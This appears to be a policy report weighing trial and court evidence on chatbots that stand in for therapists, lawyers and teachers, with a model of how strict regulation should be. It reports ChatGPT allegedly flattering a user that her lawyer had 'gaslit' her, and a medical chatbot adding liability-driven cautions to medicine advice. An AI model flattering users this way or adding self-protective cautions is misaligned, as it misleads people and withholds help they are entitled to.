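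*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined results from ten trials with 1,301 participants and found an effect on depression of 0.40 standard deviations, close to Kuta and colleagues' result. Across the eight trials that measured anxiety, the effect was 0.03, or practically nothing. If anxiety wakes Carol at three in the morning, these trials give her little reason to expect a chatbot to cure it, though the chatbot may still be company.

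People who answer an advertisement may differ from people whom a health service has failed. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a London trial that dealt with this problem by recruiting people already waiting for therapy from the National Health Service. The researchers randomly gave two-thirds of them Wysa, an older chatbot, and followed everyone for 12 weeks while their usual care continued. A trial of a current general assistant with this design would give a much better estimate of *b*. Its participants would still differ from Carol, because they would expect to see a therapist eventually and she can't get onto a waiting list.

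None of these trials is large enough to detect rare harm. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, nobody reported a safety incident, but the two chatbot groups had only 104 people, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, most trials of this size would miss it, but an app with a million users would harm 1,000 people.

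### Putting the estimates into the model

In the worked model, competent human help is worth 10 points and no help is worth 0. Suppose a good therapist improves depression by 0.8 standard deviations compared with a waiting list, a figure chosen only for illustration. A chatbot that achieves 0.4 is worth 5 points, and one that does nothing for anxiety is worth 0. When *a* is 0.14, the best strictness is 0.05 for the chatbot worth 5 points and 0.675 for the one worth 0. If a chatbot leaves users 3 points worse off than no help, the best rule is a ban.

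Errors in *a* have less effect, since halving it to 0.07 changes the best strictness by less than 0.1. A legislator with money for one study should therefore measure how much the chatbot helps or harms people without other help, rather than count how many users have given up a doctor.

The trials probably make a light rule look better than it is, because they tested products that already had guardrails and so measured the value of a restricted AI. ChatMind, for instance, directs users who mention self-harm to helplines. If guardrails like these amount to a strictness of 0.5 and the restricted chatbot is worth 5 points, then the unrestricted one is worth only 3, and the best strictness is 0.3. But skipping a visit for a mild cold harms a patient much less than the 10 points the model subtracts for it, and correcting for that would make the best rule lighter.

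### What developers' caution does

The cautions companies build into their assistants reach far more people than any state law does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied the effects of these cautions at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked online, the researchers randomly gave some of them a link to a medical chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link.

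In the logs, the chatbot brought up medicines in 59% of its replies, although patients mentioned them in only 11% of their messages. It attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it recommended diagnostic tests, it gave no caution 94.5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues think legal liability explains the difference. A developer risks a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal harm as an objective. The researchers also put the same patients' questions to six widely used models. All six recommended tests freely, but the share of medicine recommendations without a caution ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that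 these shares would vary less if the models' caution simply reflected medical evidence. The highest figure is partly due to wording, because GPT-4o often wrote that a doctor "may prescribe" a drug, which the researchers counted as a recommendation.

Patients given a link to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, against an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, against an average of 23%. If the link changed nothing for patients who ignored it, the effects on those who used the chatbot were about six times larger, making them 27 points less likely to get a prescription and 16 points more likely to have a test. Spending on medicines fell, but total spending did not clearly change. Three to six months later, the difference in prescriptions had disappeared, but patients given a link were still slightly more likely to have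 a test.

Access to the chatbot did not change how many patients kept their appointments. Because the researchers assigned access at random, this is better evidence than any survey answer about whether people use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. But it applies only to people who had already booked an appointment, and those with access seemed to give the doctor's advice less weight afterwards. Among the few patients who answered a survey, 84.5% of those given a link to the chatbot intended to follow the advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others.

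The experiment compares a cautious chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the caution. Some patients may have wanted fewer medicines because they learned that their illness would pass. To isolate the effect of caution, researchers would have to give some patients a less cautious version of the same model, which an ethics committee might be reluctant to approve.

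Whether the change helped patients depends on what the hospital was already getting wrong. Chinese hospitals have long prescribed too many antibiotics, so a chatbot that discourages medicines may partly correct this. In Kano, the doctors thought that 38% of the health workers' plans left out a medicine the patient needed, while 21% included a wrong or unnecessary one. The same caution there could prevent some unnecessary prescriptions but cause more patients to go without medicines they need, which was already the more common mistake. A developer that sets one level of caution for everyone can't suit both places.

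The patients in Sichuan also had a doctor who could order the test or overrule the chatbot's warning. If Carol's assistant tells her to have her heart tested, she still has to find someone to do it.

### State therapy bans

No study appears to have measured how any of the seven state bans that Ruder lists has affected the people living under it, and the oldest bans date only from mid-2025. The available evidence concerns companies. *Illinois bans AI therapy*, published by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, quotes one provider that decided not to operate in Illinois. It also notes that the governor described the law as protecting patients and "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The provider's decision shows that the ban reduced the supply of therapy apps, but not what their users did next.

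The effect would be hard to find in a state's health records even if it were large for the people affected. Suppose 2% of adults used a therapy app that a ban removed, and 14% of them saw a therapist instead. Only 0.28% of the state's adults would make a new visit, and normal variation in therapy visits would hide the increase. Researchers would have to follow the app's users, and ideally interview them before they lost it. In Rhode Island, whose ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, researchers have less than a month left for those interviews.

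## Evidence from courts and legal aid

Courts record who files each case, who has a lawyer and how the case ends, so researchers can follow the effect of chatbots on lawsuits more closely than on therapy. But the records don't show what the same people would have done without a chatbot, which was also the hardest thing to find out about patients.

### Why people go to court alone

Suppose a company sues Carol for $2,000 over a credit card that her husband had already paid off. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyer, so if the defence takes five hours at $300 an hour, it costs her $1,500. With a 70% chance of winning, it saves her $1,400 on average, so hiring the lawyer isn't worth the money even though she owes nothing. This example is invented, but it shows why people who aren't poor also go without lawyers. The company can spread its legal costs over thousands of similar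 suits.

When someone sued over a debt never replies to the court, the debt collector wins by default. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, alleged in a lawsuit that debt collectors there win 70% to 90% of their cases this way, and that more than 90% of the people they sue have no lawyer. It also alleged that many of the claims are bad because the person has already paid, never borrowed the money or owes a debt too old to sue over. The federal judge Lewis Kaplan describes these allegations in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (Kaplan, 2026), the ruling that dismissed the suit.

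New York has a one-page form for answering a debt suit, with a box to tick for each common defence. "It is not my debt" is easy to understand, but fewer people know whether the time limit for suing has passed or whether the company delivered the papers as the law requires.

### Free advice from people who aren't lawyers

Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to help people with that form. The volunteers, including the Reverend John Udo-Okon, a Bronx pastor, would charge nothing and follow a 12-page guide that consumer law experts had approved. They would tell clients that they weren't lawyers and refer harder cases to legal services firms.

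Texas has exempted some software from its rules on the unauthorized practice of law, and Colorado has a non-prosecution policy. In New York, anyone may publish general legal advice, but only a licensed lawyer may advise a particular person on a particular case. Upsolve could therefore print its guide as a pamphlet that explains when to tick each box, but Udo-Okon could not tell a parishioner which boxes to tick.

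In January 2022 Upsolve sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the rules violated its freedom of speech. A federal judge found that Upsolve would probably win and blocked the state from enforcing the rules against the programme. The Second Circuit set that order aside in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), holding that the rules limit speech without regard to its message, so the state need not choose the least restrictive rule that would work. Kaplan dismissed the case under that less strict test in March 2026, and later that month the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has appealed again. The Cato Institute backed it in June with Berry and Greenberg's *Upsolve v. James* (2026), which argues that New York turns a conversation into a crime solely because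 of its content.

Kaplan reasoned that a court should judge the rule by everyone who might want to give such advice, including some who would be ignorant or dishonest, and not by how good Upsolve's volunteers are. He accepted that lighter training requirements might protect clients well enough, but left that choice to the legislature. He also pointed out that New York lets law students advise clients after two semesters if a legal aid organisation supervises them.

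This may be sound constitutional law, but it means nobody in the case had to compare a trained volunteer's help with what the client would otherwise get, usually a default judgment. Kaplan called the reported default rates "shockingly high", but they did not affect the result. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, describes the central question of the new appeal as whether the state must produce evidence that such advice harms anyone.

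The programme ran under the court's protection for about three years, long enough to compare its clients' default rate with that of similar people who had no help. In the Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026), Upsolve's lawyers call the programme successful but give no figures on how clients' cases ended. One of them, Betsy Sanz, says New Yorkers already get such advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots". New Yorkers can ask ChatGPT which box to tick, but volunteers who have studied the form are not allowed to answer the same question.

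### The insurer that sued OpenAI

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a case about whether a chatbot's maker may lawfully answer legal questions. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer reminded her that she had signed a release preventing this. Nippon alleges that she then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT answered that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and represented herself. She filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices with ChatGPT's help, and then a new lawsuit, according to the complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. At least one citation in her filings was invented.

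Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, abetting abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. Illinois has a 1917 law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on an older act written for unlicensed individuals. As of October 2026, the judge had not ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

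Kalish thinks a friend who had written those motions would clearly have broken the law. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. It also says that ChatGPT is a tool that widens access to justice. In Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that people who misuse the tool are responsible for the results. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its product. It also argues that OpenAI doesn't really think of its models as text predictors, quoting OpenAI's account of a hacking incident, in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

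If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre had a competent lawyer who advised her correctly, and she replaced him with worse help. Upsolve's clients mostly had no one to help them. In the worked model, *a* is 1 for someone like Dela Torre and close to 0 for Upsolve's clients, so she would be better off under a strict rule and they would be better off under a light one. Laws on unauthorized practice treat the two alike. If OpenAI lost, it would probably make ChatGPT refuse to help anyone draft legal papers, which would protect people like Dela Torre but leave people like Carol without help with their forms.

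### More people suing without a lawyer

For about twenty years, people without lawyers accounted for a steady 11% or so of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the source of the figures below, shows how that changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A docket entry is any filing, order or hearing that a court records in a case.

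| Federal civil cases | Before ChatGPT | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Share of all cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases with only the plaintiff self-represented | 19,705 | 39,167 |
| Cases with only the defendant self-represented | 4,650 | 3,896 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

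Nearly all the growth in cases without lawyers came from people who chose to sue. Most of it was in areas where many people already sued without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and there was little in complex fields such as patents. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same, so most of the new cases seem to add to the courts' work. Some may still come from people who would once have hired a lawyer, if other clients took their place.

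Shah and Levy tested whether AI was writing the complaints by running a random sample of 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample included lawyers' complaints, although Kalish presents the 18% as a share of filings by people without lawyers. Lawyers' complaints were probably overrepresented, because the archive depends on uploads by users such as lawyers and journalists.

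Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* applies a different method to 12,842 complaints that people filed without a lawyer, in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes. It scores each complaint on three features of AI prose (sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary) and flags those with a high combined score. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT existed, so the estimate of AI use counts only the increase in flagged complaints over the earlier rate. That estimate is 13.9% of complaints written from scratch and 4.3% of those on court forms, which have less room for prose.

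### Other explanations for the rise

Neither study shows that chatbots caused the extra lawsuits. Shah and Levy say theirs does not, because everyone got the tools at the same time, leaving no comparison group without them. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says nobody has been able to show that AI is leading to cases that would otherwise have stayed out of court.

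Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers economic hardship as a rival cause. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, late payments were rising, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But those people would be defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell. Hardship could still produce plaintiffs, such as a homeowner who sues over a foreclosure.

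The response also attributes the rise in self-representation partly to the federal government's retreat from enforcing the law. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. This explanation fits a rise in plaintiffs in the areas of law these agencies enforce. But the self-represented share had already climbed from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the administration changed, so the retreat may explain part of the jump in 2025 but not how the rise began.

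The objections to AI detectors are weaker. Georgetown Law notes that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram didn't include legal text, and that such tools tend to wrongly flag writing by people who speak English as a second language. But those people were also filing complaints before 2023, when Pangram flagged only one complaint in 800. Detectors are also known to miss AI text that someone has reworded, but that would make the 18% figure too low. So AI use in complaints almost certainly rose a great deal, though some of the plaintiffs who used ChatGPT would have sued anyway and only used it for the writing.

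One finding suggests that many of these plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. Among complaints written from scratch since ChatGPT's release, 79% of those that Cohen-Sasson flagged came from plaintiffs whose names were new to the sample, compared with 70% of the others. The newcomers weren't especially poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fee the court waived, a rough sign of poverty, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But their number grew so much that, if those shares hold for all their filings, fee waivers still rose from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter.

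### How the AI-written complaints fared

Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with about six legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4. But federal judges look first for facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can't supply facts that the user leaves out. Cohen-Sasson suggests the dismissal rate is also higher because people file weaker cases when filing takes less effort, and because chatbots tend to agree with the person asking, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Dela Torre.

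Part of the gap may come from timing. AI use grew throughout the period, so flagged complaints are newer on average. A case filed in late 2025 could have finished in time to be counted only if it ended quickly, and quick endings are mostly dismissals. Too few plaintiffs won to compare win rates reliably. They won about 3 of 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 28 of 333 unflagged ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

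Shah and Levy found that results for self-represented people had barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, and these litigants still won less than 1% of the time. The two studies are compatible because, if AI wrote about 14% of complaints and judges dismissed those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only one point.

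Both comparisons are between self-represented plaintiffs, which is the right test only for someone who would have sued alone anyway. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 about a woman who filed five or six long complaints that he believes AI helped to write. The court threw out her case, and he thinks a lawyer would have recovered something for her. Nan Zhong could not get a lawyer, though he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations. He and his son then used AI to sue four universities over his son's rejected applications, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

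### The judge's time

A chatbot that helps someone file a lawsuit eases the shortage of lawyers but adds work for the courts, which are also in short supply. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, and current guidance forbids federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Docket entries per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases rose by 158%. If judges fall behind, people who never used a chatbot will also have to wait.

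No such delay has appeared yet. Self-represented cases filed since 2023 have ended about as quickly as those filed from 2015 to 2019. Courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may be giving each filing less attention, which the length of a case wouldn't reveal.

By a rough calculation from Shah and Levy's figures, lawyers have added more to this load than self-represented people have. About 206,000 cases in 2025 had lawyers on both sides, and at 4.3 extra docket entries each, they added about 885,000 entries. The growth in self-represented cases added about 570,000. This supports Georgetown Law's complaint that Shah and Levy blame poor people for the strain on courts. But judges need longer for a self-represented person's papers, because they must read them generously and overlook technical faults.

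In the worked model, extra load on the courts belongs in D, the damage each AI user does to the human service. If every ten AI-assisted lawsuits did 10 points of harm to one other litigant, D would be 1 and the best strictness would rise by 0.125. A regulator who can only restrict chatbots should take that into account, but courts have other remedies. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI or sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main judges. Cohen-Sasson favours better sorting of new filings over a ban on litigants' use of AI, which would be hard to enforce.

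### Which outcome should count

Chatbots have done little to raise the share of cases won by people who sue without a lawyer, but they may have increased the number who get something. Settlements in self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Whether the extra settlements justify the extra dismissals depends on what the settlements were worth, how much of the rise AI caused, and what the dismissed plaintiffs spent, including a $405 filing fee for those without a waiver.

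Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value in itself, even for someone who loses. That is plausible for a plaintiff whose complaint a judge has read and answered, but less so for one who believed a chatbot's assurance that she would win and doesn't understand why the case ended.

Avoiding a default judgment is the first outcome to count for a defendant like Carol, but a better measure is how often courts order people to pay money they don't owe. A person who owes the full amount and has no defence may only postpone the judgment and run up more interest by answering the lawsuit.

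Fewer defaults would also take up more court time. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 debt suits, 800 people default, at five minutes of court time each, and 200 contest the claim, at an hour each, for a total of about 270 hours. If chatbots led half of the defaulters to contest their claims instead, the total would rise to about 630 hours. Courts can handle so many debt cases at their present speed partly because most of the people sued never reply. Some of the extra hours would go to catching claims that should have failed.

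### State courts and the missing trials

Carol's case would be in a state court. State and local courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, usually with lower fees and simpler rules than federal courts. Shah and Levy conjecture that AI will have a larger effect there, and they have started to collect state data.

Georgetown Law points to evidence that corporate filers already use AI in state courts, particularly for debt collection. Rules on unauthorized practice of law don't prevent this, because a collector's lawyer is licensed and may use AI to prepare thousands of suits. The same rules could stop a chatbot from telling the people being sued how to respond. A restriction that looks neutral would then let AI make suing cheaper while keeping defence as hard as before, and more people would lose by default.

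The National Center for State Courts has conceded that few legal AI tools have been rigorously studied, and older research on human help doesn't easily predict how well they will work. Shah and Levy cite a randomised study in a Massachusetts court as evidence that legal help improves results, while Cohen-Sasson cites the same study to warn that superficial help often doesn't. Both can be true if full representation improves results and partial help often doesn't. A chatbot that drafts a document but can't appear in court is closer to partial help.

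A trial with debtors would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people sued by debt collectors to get either a chatbot built around the state's answer form or the form alone, as happens now. About 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the default rate from 80% to 70%. Measuring whether fewer people had to pay debts they didn't owe would take a larger trial and lawyers to check the claims. A third group with a trained volunteer would test what Upsolve proposed.

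In legal aid offices, the researchers could give AI to randomly chosen staff, count how many more clients they help, and have senior lawyers check the advice for errors. Both trials should follow cases to the end, because better paperwork may not lead to better results, as the Kenyan clinics found.

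## Evidence from schools

Education already has dozens of AI trials, unlike legal aid. Most pupils have a teacher, so the AI usually replaces a lesson, which in a bad school is a poor one.

### An after-school programme in Benin City

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils in the first year of senior school, who are typically 15, could volunteer for extra English sessions with a chatbot, and about half did. A lottery gave 657 of them a place and left 671 with only their normal classes. For six weeks in June and July 2024, the winners could attend two 90-minute sessions a week in the school computer lab, and on average they attended 72% of them. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that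 told Copilot to act as a tutor rather than supply answers, then walked around keeping the pairs on topic. The teachers had three days' training and did not teach the material themselves.

The winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the other group, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 59th percentile. The more widely quoted figure, 0.31, comes from a test that also included questions on AI and digital skills, which the other group had no special reason to know. On the schools' own exam, which covered the full year of English, the gain was 0.21.

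Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the others took the final test, so the result could be wrong if the pupils who missed it differed between the two groups. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils, and it stayed positive. Leaving out the largest school cut the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16. Two World Bank reviewers, San Martin and Sajid (2025), reran the team's code and reproduced every table and figure, which rules out calculation errors but not bias from the missing pupils.

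The comparison group is a bigger limitation, because it got no extra lessons. The gain is the combined effect of up to 18 more hours of English, a teacher in the room, a computer and Copilot. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the teacher's time explains much of it, since human tutoring tends to do little in groups of 30. They suggest a further trial in which teachers tutor some pupils one to one without technology. The trial shows that the programme was better than sending pupils home, which is what an education minister needs to know before banning it, but not whether the same teachers would have done as well with textbooks.

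De Simone and colleagues also equate the gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary Nigerian schooling. That conversion implies that a normal year adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the figure depends as much on how little pupils usually learn as on the programme.

### A chatbot that answers and one that gives hints

A Turkish experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which a journal published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

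Some classes practised with their books and notes. Others had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. A third group used the same model, instructed to give hints but never the answer. Teachers had given this version the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils usually make on it. The scores below, out of 100, are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

| What pupils had during practice | Practice score | Exam score, with no help |
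|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%, or 0.19 standard deviations. Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only about half the time. The researchers concluded that copying did more damage than the wrong answers. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others.

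This is evidence for restricting how the tool answers, because the hint rule removed nearly all the harm while every pupil kept the tool. It isn't evidence for a ban, because pupils with the hint chatbot did about as well in the exam as pupils with no AI. A school that kept AI out of these sessions would also have had about the same exam results. A ban is worse than a hint rule mainly because it leaves pupils with the ordinary chatbots on their phones.

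In the worked model, the AI loses some users each time its rules get stricter. The hint rule drove none away in this classroom, where teachers kept pupils from opening other sites. At home, a pupil tired of hints can switch to another app. The rule also depended on good teachers, who wrote the solutions and listed the common mistakes. Newer models need less help with school maths, but a school with weak teachers would struggle to list the mistakes.

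### Tools that explain and tools that do the work

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research on AI in schools for Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026). Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection were fit to test cause and effect. An AI model did some of the early sorting, so the reviewers may have missed a few papers. Most of the studies of students' own use of AI took place at universities.

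Walker and colleagues distinguish between using AI to understand new material and using it to produce the work. Students generally learned more from explanations and guided practice than from having the AI write the essay or solve the problem, though neither use helped consistently. In one of the 52 studies, Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while those without ChatGPT spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. In another study, American undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more about it a week later than those who used ordinary sources.

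The distinction is hard to test because it depends on how students use a chatbot, and the same chatbot can explain a proof or write it out for copying. In the American study, gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations, but students chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation at once scored higher than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. A law requiring every school chatbot to give only hints would fit the Turkish result but not this one. The American students were adults recruited online, so they may have had less reason to copy than a 15-year-old whose practice counts towards a grade, as it did in Turkey.

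The largest study of everyday use covers 3.2 million interactions on an American maths platform, by students who had not been given an AI tutor. After ChatGPT's release, older students began to spend less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot than on graph-based problems, which were harder to paste. Under supervision, their odds of getting the easily pasted problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph-based ones. Rismanchian, who led the study, calls this "cognitive surrender" in an interview published by FutureEd.

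### Does AI help more where teaching is poor?

If a tool's value depends on what people would have without it, the same tool should do more good in a weak school than in a strong one. A trial in Sierra Leone fits this. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and an organisation called Fab AI, reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Port Loko District. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their maths lessons, in a mode that mostly asks pupils questions. Teachers planned and led those lessons, and pupils shared a device in pairs. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, although the uncertainty is large (0.03 to 0.49). The AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so extra teaching time probably doesn't explain the result, as it might in Nigeria. All the teachers had the same training, whether or not they used Gemini. Google was testing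 its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

The gain was smaller in Tennessee, where the alternative to the AI tutor was better. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils at 18 middle schools for two years. Pupils who were behind in maths already had daily sessions in groups of about four to eight. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to practice on Khan Academy, a maths website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and ordinary software. The grades that switched gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

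That trial also gives reason to doubt that the AI caused the gain, which was about the size expected from Khan Academy practice without AI, based on earlier research. The median pupil sent Khanmigo a message on a third of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested the AI separately in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They gave more than 6,000 pupils in the same county practice software either with or without the AI. According to Walker and colleagues, pupils with the AI worked more slowly, finished fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test.

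An Indian trial of Khan Academy's practice software, in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, found much larger gains. All the schools had the software, and randomly chosen ones also got a staff member whose only job was to keep the internet working, protect practice time and supervise pupils. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that this support raised use from about 7 minutes a week to 47, and maths scores by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. The Tennessee programme added about 30 minutes of practice a week, which isn't much less, for a gain perhaps a sixth as large. The tests and pupils differ too much for an exact comparison, but the Tennessee pupils gave up small-group teaching for the software, and the Indian pupils probably gave up less.

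The worked model can represent this with one change. Everyone in a lesson has a teacher, so *a* is 1, but a lesson isn't always worth the 10 points the model gives to competent help. If it is worth *h*, the best strictness is (4 − b + h)/8. For an AI with b = 2, the best rule is a ban during lessons if a lesson is worth 10 points, a strictness of 0.625 if it is worth 3, and 0.375 if it is worth 1.

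Pupils who are behind don't necessarily gain the most, however. In Sierra Leone, a pupil whose earlier maths skill was one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below average gained 0.06. In Benin City, too, stronger pupils gained more, as did those from better-off homes, who were more used to computers. So AI may narrow the gap between weak and good schools while widening the gap between pupils within the weak schools.

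Giving AI to weak teachers can also harm their pupils' learning. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye, with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, that gave some of the teachers a GPT-4o assistant for one semester. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils of the lower-performing teachers, and pupils' motivation and confidence dropped. The teachers mostly used the assistant to make teaching materials, which they barely revised. In an American trial, by contrast, an AI that suggested replies to tutors during live maths sessions helped pupils of the weakest tutors most. Perhaps weak tutors find it easier to use a good suggestion for their next sentence than to judge a whole worksheet.

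### AI against human tutors

A school could also pay for human tutors. Oreopoulos and Low put the average gain from tutoring at about 0.3 standard deviations. They put the cost of intensive programmes at several thousand dollars per pupil per year, compared with about $15 for their own.

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths platform, report a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When a pupil needed help, either a human tutor or an AI wrote the replies, and expert tutors checked each AI message before sending it. Pupils who had the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The result applies to AI with a skilled person checking every message, and a school that can't find tutors would probably struggle to find checkers.

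*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. It reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors, but it counts results as equivalent if they differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. That leaves room for a sizeable difference, since the median education trial in poorer countries finds a gain of only 0.10 standard deviations. People preparing for a graduate exam are also keener to learn than most 13-year-olds. Neither trial tests the choice a poor school faces, between an unsupervised AI and the teacher it has.

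### Electricity, devices and language

The team behind the Nigerian trial chose schools with computer labs, so the schools were not typical. Even in these schools, power cuts and internet failures were common, and many pupils had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks. *Arapai* (2026) cites a UNESCO policy brief that identifies connectivity as the main barrier to AI tutoring in low-income countries. *Arapai* also describes a tutor that works offline. In a school without electricity, it makes no difference whether the rules on AI are strict or lenient, and a government that wants to help its pupils would do better to focus on power and devices.

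Reading is another barrier. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that gaps in literacy and computer skills held back some pupils, even though the pupils were 13 or older. A text chatbot would be little use to the many ten-year-olds in poorer countries who can't read a simple story. Speech could help if the tool works in the child's language. In Arizona, a maths tutor called Goblins could talk with pupils in English, Spanish and six other languages. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that it seemed to reach pupils who were learning English and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. The half of the 6,000 pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored higher on the state's maths test, but they may have been keener on maths to begin with. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026)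 says that technology helps such schools only when its designers allow for cost, infrastructure and what teachers can manage.

### Do school bans hurt the pupils with the worst teachers?

Critics of school chatbot bans like those in New York City and Los Angeles can argue that the bans do the most harm to pupils without good teachers. Suppose Ella and Marcus are eighth-graders in a district that adopted one. Ella's father checks her algebra and pays for a chatbot at home. Marcus's mother works nights, and since his maths teacher left in October a substitute has handed out worksheets. The ban seems to leave Ella no worse off but to take away the chatbot that was Marcus's only tutor.

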